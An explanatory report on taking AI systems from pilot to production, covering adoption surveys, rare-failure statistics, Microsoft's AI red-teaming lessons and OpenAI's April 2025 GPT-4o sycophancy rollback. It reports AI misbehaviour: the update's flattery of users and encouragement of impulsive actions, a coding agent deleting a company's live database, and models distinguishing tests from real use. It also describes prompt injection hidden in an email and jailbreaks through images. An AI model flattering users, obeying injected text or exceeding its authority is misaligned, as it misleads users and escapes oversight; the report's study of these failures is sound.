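# How AI systems move from pilot to production, and the risks that appear there

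## Why organisations move AI from pilot to production, and what changes when they do

An organisation that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) usually begins with a pilot, a limited trial in which the system has few users, runs on chosen data and has little authority to act. If the trial goes well, the organisation may put the system into production, where it does real work for real users on live data. Deployment means both that step and the period when the system runs in production.

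Companies treat ordinary software in much the same way. Most recent AI systems add a difficulty because they use large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Engineers cannot predict from a model's code how it will answer a particular customer. They have to try it, and a pilot is a small number of tries under favourable conditions. Some systems have done well in their trials and badly afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had passed the company's tests, and a year later a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS.

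### From prototype to full use

Staff at a hypothetical furniture retailer answer 8,000 customer chats a day, mostly about deliveries and refunds. Two engineers connect a language model to the shop's returns policy and get sensible answers to fifty questions they wrote themselves. This prototype shows little more than that the idea can work.

Next they collect 1,000 old chats, run the assistant on them and ask experienced staff to grade the answers. This is an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of inputs with no live users. The pilot then runs for six weeks. Twenty staff see a draft answer beside each chat and correct it before anything reaches the customer. The assistant cannot look up an order or pay a refund. The managers choose the twenty, probably from the more patient and curious employees, and keep awkward cases such as injury claims out of the trial.

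When the managers decide to go ahead, they use a staged rollout, in which the assistant answers 1% of chats directly, then 5%, then 25%, while the engineers watch complaints, refund totals and how many customers ask for a human. They may also run an A/B test, which compares two versions of the service by giving each to a randomly chosen group of customers. If the results turn bad, they return customers to the earlier arrangement, which is called a rollback.

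By the end the assistant handles nearly every chat without a human editor, reads live order records and pays refunds of up to £50 without human approval. It has become an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. Each step towards this was small and sensible, but the six-week pilot tested only a drafting aid whose output a person edited. Its good results therefore apply only in part to the system the retailer now runs.

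### How often pilots reach production

Evidence on whether AI systems tend to reach production comes mostly from consultancies, and the answer depends on what they count.

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisations were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These percentages count organisations, so a bank that ran thirty pilots and scaled one agent in its IT department would count as scaling. Among respondents whose organisations used AI of any kind, 44% described it as scaling across the enterprise, 34% said they were piloting it and 22% said they were still experimenting.

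Bain's *Executive Survey*, from the third quarter of 2025, is more relevant to the question because it has figures for pilots. Among 197 respondents, 40% of pilots in software development had moved to scale, and 32% in customer service. Sales, marketing and general office work fell between a fifth and a third. Bain uses these figures to counter the "popular misconception" that AI never gets past the pilot stage. That is fair, though even in software development most pilots had not moved to scale. Some of those had probably started too recently to have done so by the time of the survey.

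Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since every participating organisation already had at least one AI system in daily use. 54% expected to reach the 40% mark within three to six months, but this finding deserves little weight because managers' forecasts about AI have a poor record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, and a year later only 14% reported that it had.

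Surveys show more AI uses reaching production, but the overall share is less clear. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied were in full production, double the share of the year before. In an earlier survey of US companies, Bain found that the average number of uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. The consultancy BCG is less optimistic, describing a small group of firms that capture most of the value they expected and a much larger group that has not managed to scale its use of AI.

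All of these firms sell advice on AI, and they can gain both from the message that AI works and from the message that most companies get it wrong without help. National statistics offices have no such stake, but they generally ask simpler questions. The US Census Bureau, for example, uses its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask firms whether they use AI. The answers help check claims about adoption but don't show what happens to pilots.

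The best-known pessimistic figure is that 95% of AI pilots fail. It comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, a research effort that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They report that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool made for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one.

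The 95% is everyone outside that last group, including the 40% of organisations that never investigated such a tool and another 40% that investigated but went no further. Only 15% ran a pilot without success. On these numbers, the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot is 75%.

Challapally and colleagues also define success inconsistently. Beside the chart, they count a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that hundreds of people use every day is in production, but it fails this test if nobody mentioned an effect. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, while the summary refers to pilots "extracting millions in value". Estrada (2025), who brought the figure to a wide audience in *Fortune*, described the 5% as pilots that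 achieve "rapid revenue acceleration" and gave the number of interviews as 150 instead of 52.

These percentages are uncertain. Challapally and colleagues call them "directionally accurate" and warn that a six-month window may understate success. If the percentages are based on the 52 organisations they interviewed, 5% is only two or three organisations. Project NANDA also builds infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends roughly that kind of system. The same chart shows a smaller drop from pilot to implementation for general-purpose chatbots, which 50% of organisations had piloted and 40% had implemented.

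A large company that uses AI probably has some of it in production by now, most likely a chatbot. But a particular pilot of a custom tool had perhaps a 25% to 40% chance of reaching production by late 2025, and the odds seem to be improving.

### Why organisations go ahead

The most obvious reason is financial. The retailer's pilot saves twenty people a few minutes per chat and costs two engineers' salaries, so it can pay for itself only if the assistant takes on the other chats. In *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), OpenAI argues more generally from the history of steam engines and semiconductors, which produced significant economic value after firms had put them to use at scale. OpenAI has a commercial interest in convincing its more than one million business customers of this, but the point is hard to dispute.

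Moving AI into production does not guarantee the expected value. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37% from 2025 to 2026, while the share scaling AI rose. Eighty per cent said AI had made them personally more productive, but much of that gain is either lost before it reaches company profits or has yet to show up there.

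Fear of competitors also pushes organisations to move AI into production. In Bain's survey, 44% of technology companies saw a high or very high risk that AI would disrupt their industry. The companies that make the models feel the same pressure. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable rival.

Models keep improving, which changes the decision about moving to production even if the organisation does nothing. A pilot that disappointed with last year's model may succeed with this year's. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

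Employees start using AI before the pilot ends. Challapally and colleagues report that workers at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The 90% figure comes from the same small, self-selected sample as the 95% figure. If it is even roughly right, employees at a company that holds back still use AI in their daily work, through private accounts that the company cannot monitor.

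The last reason is to get feedback from real customers, who ask things that no tester thought of. Engineers can learn from their complaints and abandoned chats where the assistant is weak, but this only helps if somebody acts on it. Challapally and colleagues blame stalled pilots above all on tools that do not retain feedback or adapt to the work around them.

### Releasing early and holding back

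AI developers have turned the argument for learning from feedback into a policy called iterative deployment. They release a system early and in steps, learn from what goes wrong, and correct it before releasing the next, more powerful version. Defenders of the policy argue that a laboratory cannot foresee how millions of people will use a system, so longer testing there adds little and the first release will bring surprises whenever it comes. They would rather have those surprises while the system is still fairly weak. Gradual release also gives users, regulators and security teams time to adjust, which one large jump after a long silence would not.

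The objection is that developers learn from mistakes that harm other people. Customers who receive a wrong answer did not agree to take part in an experiment. Some never find out that the answer was wrong, and then the developer learns nothing either. Early release can also intensify the competition that makes caution difficult, since each new product puts pressure on rivals to respond.

Iterative deployment works well when an organisation can detect a failure, absorb the loss and fix the fault. If the retailer's assistant pays a £40 refund by mistake, the error shows up in the accounts, the shop bears the loss and the engineers fix the fault by the end of the week. But a criminal who gets a working method of attack from a powerful model will not report it, and will still have the method after the model is rolled back.

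In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's recent measures as first steps towards following the law that he proposes for frontier AI. At the same time, he announced a delay in training a model that does not exist yet, and the press partly confused this with the release pause, which keeps a finished model from the general public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the training delay would last at least six weeks, so that the company could protect the model's weights (the learned settings that make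 up the model) from theft and improve its alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values).

Amodei argues for slowing AI development during its most dangerous stretch. He calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He also concedes a tension in his company's strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards safer practice but its lead speeds up the whole field. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

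Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. He wants a longer halt and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, using the time to seek an international agreement. His estimate does not cover the release pause, but that measure has a similar limit, because holding a model back from customers does not affect what the developer does with it internally.

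Caution may hurt companies commercially less than they fear. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's price is weak evidence. Companies can also limit a release rather than withhold it entirely, much as the retailer staged its rollout. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps such as giving new models to selected partners first.

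### What changes in production

Deloitte attributes stalled pilots to the difference between what a pilot requires and what production requires. A small team can run a pilot in a few months on clean data in an isolated environment. Production also requires connections to existing systems, security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring and maintenance, so a project that managers expected to take three months can take eighteen. Many companies prefer to fund another cheap pilot instead. About a third of the dissatisfied respondents in Bain's survey said the technology had worked in the pilot but had not scaled.

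The same differences create risks for the retailer. The twenty employees in the pilot knew the returns policy and wrote clear questions, but customers, some of them distressed and a few dishonest, misspell product names, write in Polish, paste in three complaints at once or try to talk the assistant into a discount.

Live data also differ from the old chats. Order records contain duplicates and gaps that the engineers removed from the test set. Customers' messages and attachments come from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible, where a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The data also change as the shop switches couriers, adds a new product range and rewrites its refund policy, so an assistant that was accurate in March becomes less so by October. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate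 to outcomes, that can make its outputs less accurate.

Mistakes have more serious consequences when an AI system has the authority to act. An error that an employee could correct in ten seconds during the pilot can become a wrong payment or a mistaken promise to a customer in production. Organisations are granting this authority faster than they are learning to supervise it. In Deloitte's survey, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, and 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

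The retailer's assistant also depends on systems around the model: a search tool that finds the right policy page, a payment system, a filter for abusive language and the servers of the company that supplies the model. A fault in any of them can produce a bad answer even when the model works well. Each has its own update schedule, so the combination the engineers tested may last only a few weeks. Bain found that most worries about generative AI had eased slightly over the year, but worries about data security and privacy had grown, especially at companies that had moved from pilots to production.

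### The arithmetic of rare failures

The increase in the number of uses may be the most important change, and its effect is the easiest to calculate. If p is the chance of a serious failure in one use, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a system that fails seriously once in every 100,000 uses, 1,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. At 10 million uses a day, the same system would fail seriously about 100 times a day.

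A team that wants a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once needs to run about 300,000 tests. Few organisations run that many, and fewer have enough people to grade the answers.

The same calculation can also be used to estimate how high the failure rate could be after a test with no failures. A system with failure rate p passes 1,000 tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the system would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

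| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 100 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But the furniture retailer handles 8,000 chats a day, so even if it finds no serious errors in 1,000 old chats, it cannot rule out about 24 a day.

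Real tests usually don't meet the assumptions of the rule of three. The tests should be independent, but 1,000 tests made up of fifty questions, each worded twenty ways, may give little more information than fifty tests, for which the bound is about 6%. They should also resemble real use, which tests in a pilot with chosen users and clean data do not. The rule also assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker who finds the one message in 100,000 that makes the assistant pay out can send it repeatedly. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, searches for such messages directly but gives no failure rate. Some developers now try to forecast rare failures before release.

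A staged rollout is more likely to expose rare failures when each stage includes more uses. For a service with 10 million daily uses, a 1% stage means 100,000 uses a day, and a failure with odds of 1 in 100,000 per use has about a 63% chance of occurring on the first day. The retailer's 1% stage is 80 chats a day, so the chance of the same failure occurring in the first week is about half a per cent.

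Someone also has to notice the failure. An employee who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day from the large service would take 100 days, on average, to find one instance, and by then the failure would have happened about 10,000 times. Customers' complaints will usually reveal it sooner, if customers can tell that something went wrong.

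## Testing before release: red-teaming and penetration testing at Microsoft

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will probably not turn up in 1,000 ordinary tests, so organisations also search for failures deliberately. In penetration testing, testers attack a computer system, with authorisation and within an agreed scope, to find security flaws. Red-teaming also covers harmful behaviour that involves no break-in. Microsoft does both, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how its AI red team works and what it has found.

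### How a penetration test runs

In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares a penetration test to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does harm. The furniture retailer could order a penetration test for its chat assistant.

The retailer and the testers first agree the scope: what the testers may attack, when, by what means, and whom to call if something breaks. The retailer also needs permission from the suppliers that own systems the assistant depends on. The UK government's guidance for its own digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires a supplier's explicit consent before anyone tests its software. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* describes scope as one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test. If the retailer leaves the refund system out of scope,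 the testers may report no problems without having checked refunds.

In the next stage, exploration, the testers find out which machines and programs they can reach and which versions those programs run, then compare the versions with public databases of known flaws. Automated scanners do much of this faster than people, but people catch obscure problems that scanners miss.

A scanner shows only that a flaw may exist, so testers try to exploit the flaw to confirm it. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes exploration and attack as a loop. A successful attack often gives testers only limited access, which they use to explore further and find the next weakness. In most tests, they look for combinations of flaws that would let an intruder get further than any single flaw would.

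The testers then write a report that explains how serious each weakness is and how easily an attacker could use it. The retailer's engineers fix the weaknesses. The *Penetration Testing Guide* (2022) from CREST, an accreditation body for security testers, treats finding the root cause, such as why nobody had updated an old program, as a separate job from fixing the weakness. Finally, the testers try the same attacks again. Claranet's *Cyber Security Service Description* (2024) lists retesting as a standard part of the service the company offers to public-sector buyers.

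Penetration tests use real attacks and can damage the systems they target. NIST's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), a summary of a longer document, suggests testing outside working hours or on a duplicate of the production system. A duplicate is safer, but one with invented customers and no live payments differs from production in some of the same ways a pilot does.

The UK guidance tells teams to test often while they build, and to bring in an outside tester before a service opens to the public or uses real people's data. In 2008, NIST thought a yearly penetration test of an organisation's network might be enough, given the cost and the risk. But an AI assistant's supplier may change the underlying model every few months, so the model could change several times between yearly tests.

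### Who does the work at Microsoft

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 out of its existing red-teaming work. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. With language models, it had more products and more kinds of harm to test for. Between 2021 and October 2024 it carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications.

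The red team's operators plan and run the attacks with help from others. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps define what counts as harmful content. Specialists judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons that the operators cannot assess. Psychologists, sociologists and medical experts help write guidelines for conversations with vulnerable users. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them.

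The testers don't check their own fixes under this arrangement, but they still work for the company that wants to release the product. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" because of that commercial interest. This goes too far if it means that employees can't find serious faults, since Microsoft's employees have found them in Microsoft's products. The conflict of interest matters more after the testers report their findings, when someone has to decide whether a fault is serious enough to delay a launch.

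The team describes every threat in the same five parts: the system under test (a model or application), the actor the testers imitate, the techniques that person uses, the weakness that makes those techniques work, and the impact, meaning the resulting harm. In one of the paper's examples, a scammer (the actor) hides a prompt injection (the technique) in an email to someone whose AI assistant (the system) summarises their messages. The weakness is that models struggle to separate their user's instructions from other people's text. As a result, the user could click on a malicious link (the impact).

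Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the potential impact and working backwards to the attack, because a team that starts from a favourite attack may find a problem that doesn't matter in practice. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded messages doesn't need testing with encoded attacks. A model that is fairly harmless as a writing assistant may be dangerous when it summarises patient records.

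### An outdated video program and a distressed user

Two of the paper's five case studies show how much the word "failure" has to cover.

| | Video-processing product | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker | A person in distress |
| Technique | Uploads a specially made video file | Talks to the chatbot over several turns |
| Weakness | An outdated program for handling video | Inadequate safety training of the model |
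| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible harm to the person's mental health |

The video product used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to process video. That version had a known type of flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests to places the outsider cannot reach. An attacker could have used it to get at resources inside the service. The flaw was unrelated to AI, and an ordinary video-sharing website could have had the same one. A standard penetration test could find it by checking the version and trying an attack. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Testers can check the fix by uploading the attack file again.

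For the chatbot, the testers played people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or talked about harming themselves. No database lists the wrong things to say to a grieving person, so Microsoft was writing guidelines with people from outside disciplines. These were to include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the harm each might do. The guidelines were unfinished when the paper appeared.

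Even with good guidelines, a worrying reply is hard to assess. The model may answer differently next time, so the testers don't know how often it will reply like that. They have little insight into why it did so or which other messages would have the same effect, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful. Conventional security flaws are usually easier to reproduce, explain and rank. The team's form also shows its origins in security work. The entry for the distressed user lists "defense evasion" among the tactics, though such a user is not trying to evade anything.

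Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, even if the words are identical. They criticise most AI safety research for assuming an attacker. Penetration testers also assume one, so they would have missed the chatbot's problem.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It would have missed the video flaw because benchmarks normally don't test the servers around the model. It could cover distressed users, but only after someone had decided what counts as a bad reply. The advantage of a benchmark is that anyone can run it on several models and compare the scores, whereas red-team reports are hard to compare because the testers tried different things. Harms that a red team discovers can also be turned into benchmark questions later.

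In practice, penetration testing and AI red-teaming overlap. In one operation, Microsoft's testers combined weaknesses in a model with access to the software around it and could then extract private user data. A team that tested only the model or only the software could have missed this attack.

### What software can do and what people have to do

The team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free software framework that stores test prompts, rewrites them in many variations, uses one model to attack another over several turns and scores the replies. It lets testers try far more attacks and repeat the same attack many times, which matters when a system answers differently each time.

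People still choose which risks to examine, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. They also check the scoring, because a model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content but is a poor judge of whether medical advice is dangerous. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts describing people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand.

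Testing across languages and cultures also requires people. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals and resistance to attack carried over from English to the other three languages surprisingly well, although the later stage of training had been in English only. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for languages with much less text online than these four. Testers may also read and view a lot of disturbing material, and the paper recommends that they be able to step away from it and get mental health support.

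Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic attacks often worked as well as mathematical methods from academic research, and sometimes better. Those methods find inputs that break a model, but they usually need full access to its inner workings, which commercial products rarely give. One model that took both pictures and text usually refused harmful requests when they were typed but was much easier to fool through pictures. A company with a small budget can therefore do useful red-teaming with a few inventive people who have ordinary access.

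Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can create a new fault. The testing team does not expect to find every fault. As in other branches of computer security, it aims to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

The paper is better evidence of what red-teaming can find than of how much it misses. It describes five of more than 80 operations and gives no count of the faults that customers or attackers found after the team finished.

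### How many companies do this

Survey estimates of how common such testing is vary, mainly because the surveys measure different things. The broadest measure is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which found that 64% of organisations had some process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that checked them once. A "process" could be a questionnaire for the supplier, so the figure covers much more than red-teaming. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public officials.

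Surveys with stricter questions about AI testing find that around 30% of organisations do it. In a survey of more than 100 security leaders by the security company SandboxAQ, 79% of organisations used AI in production and 28% had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment (BetaNews, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025). In a survey of more than 4,400 people by the testing company Applause, a third of organisations used rigorous methods such as red-teaming (Data Centre Solutions, *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*). In 2026 the advisory firm IANS found that 71% of security chiefs had not tested their AI systems at all (*CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*).

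HackerOne, which sells security testing, published more confusing survey results in March 2026. *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that 89% of organisations lacked comprehensive testing for AI, yet two-thirds formally tested at least 61% of their AI systems. Respondents came from companies with more than $250 million in revenue, which may partly explain the second figure. HackerOne also announced a 28-point "AI Security Gap", apparently calculated by subtracting the two-thirds from the 94% of organisations that ran more AI systems than a year before, but the difference between those two shares has no clear meaning.

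THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations had red-teamed their AI. The headline gives the figure as 6% of "student-facing systems", but the survey counted organisations, not systems. Kiteworks, a security company, surveyed 225 respondents across ten industries, so if a tenth of them were in education, the 6% represents one or two people.

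Most of these figures come from firms that sell security products or advice and benefit when testing looks rare. Still, by 2026 most large organisations probably checked the security of their AI tools in some way, and perhaps three in ten had tested them using methods similar to Microsoft's.

### What the leading laboratories report

The companies that build the most capable models do much more. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). These frameworks set out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically, a developer measures whether a new model has a dangerous capability. If the model crosses a threshold, or comes so close that the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards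 and then assesses the remaining risk, often with red-teaming.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all test whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, and their frameworks all cover AI that speeds up AI research. Google also tests for harmful manipulation and misalignment. Microsoft lets low- and medium-risk models proceed under its ordinary programme but requires further review and safeguards for high- and critical-risk ones.

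These tests have changed some releases. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

But the frameworks are largely voluntary, and outsiders can rarely check how well a company follows its own framework. Bengio and colleagues note that, unlike aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks usually lack explicit numerical limits on risk. Most also concentrate on catastrophes, so a chatbot that mishandles a distressed user would pass. Developers have other checks for everyday behaviour, but OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release of the ChatGPT update that the company withdrew in April 2025.

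### Why the tests predict real behaviour poorly

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. They give three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named for. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often score well by using shortcuts instead of the ability being tested. Changing the test format can also change the same model's score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats. A company that tests a model on its own and then deploys it as an agent may therefore have a score that doesn't apply to the system it uses.

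Even a sound benchmark score may not predict how a model performs in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A second study found unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had done well on benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because even an excellent model would give some bad answers in that many interactions.

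Testers also cannot anticipate everything, because people use general-purpose models for so many things and a simple rewording can get past safety training that blocks the original request. Most organisations don't try to list the possible misuses systematically, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Many companies that adopt AI have no evaluation staff of their own. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) point out in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that these companies rely on ready-made tests that rarely address the questions they care about most. Attacks also continue after testing ends. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools in production at more than 90 organisations in 2025.

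Bengio and colleagues add that testing has become harder since their previous report, partly because more models can tell a test from real use.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that much of this criticism wrongly treats it as a way to predict how often serious failures will happen. Its purpose is to find those failures so that someone can fix them.

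This reply is right about the outdated video program. Ordinary customers would never have uploaded the malicious file, so the failure rate in normal use was practically zero. That rate would have been useless, because an attacker who knew about the flaw could have used it every time. Microsoft needed to know that the flaw existed, and it didn't need the rate once the engineers had repaired the flaw.

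The reply is weaker for a model's behaviour, because engineers usually can't remove a bad behaviour completely. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. A patient red team will therefore find something wrong with every model, so a manager can't decide which model to release by whether the red team succeeded.

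It helps if the team reports how much effort the attack took. Few customers will bother to talk the retailer's assistant into a £40 refund if skilled testers need two weeks to do it, but the shop has a problem if someone with no special skill can do it in five minutes. Reporting effort fits Microsoft's aim of making attacks take more effort than they are worth, and testers can measure effort without knowing how many people will try the attack.

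When a red team finds nothing, managers will want to treat the result as proof of safety, but it may only mean that the testers had too little time or the wrong ideas. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company that defends red-teaming by saying it only looks for failures and doesn't measure risk can't then cite a clean result as evidence that the risk is low.

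Some red teams do publish violation rates, which are easy to misread. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 prompts about misusing computers. The leading open-weight model, one whose learned settings anyone can download, broke the rules on 44% of them. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. But the testers chose these prompts, so the rates don't show how often violations would occur in real use. Suppose a service handled 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 resembled the test prompts. Of those 1,000 requests, the open-weight model would break the rules on about 440, and either of the best two on fewer than 10. If only one request in a million resembled the prompts, the open-weight model would produce four or five violations a day. The test gives a good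 idea of which model resists misuse better, but the number of violations depends mostly on how common such requests are, which the red team doesn't know.

That missing figure matters most for the distressed user. Nobody is attacking the chatbot, so the effort needed for an attack is irrelevant. The company has to know roughly how many such conversations to expect and in what share of them the chatbot will reply badly. Repeating a test conversation 50 times gives a rate for that conversation, but real people will say other things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which the new model responds to the openings of earlier real conversations. The developer can then state the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter.

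## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had no such forecast for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than they deserve. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses something that called for correction or resistance. Praise for a sound business plan is accurate, so it doesn't count. Praise for a hopeless plan does, and it could cost somebody their savings.

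The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about extravagant praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

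OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday had decided that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This is quick but has less effect than retraining. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and that paying users were to follow later that day.

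The March version that OpenAI had just restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI also expanded the update from a small A/B test to all its users in about a day, so everyone already had it when the two days of monitoring began.

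### What the release checks measured

OpenAI's checks began with offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, including most of those on behaviour, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

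Next, experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt it was slightly off. In OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy at this stage, and some testers worried more about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

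Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, and also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A request for an opinion on a cereal café fits neither category. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress over time.

OpenAI tested only potentially frontier models for catastrophic risks, and red-teamed only those models and risky new kinds of product. It expected the April release to be a fairly subtle update to a model almost a year old, so it probably did neither for that release.

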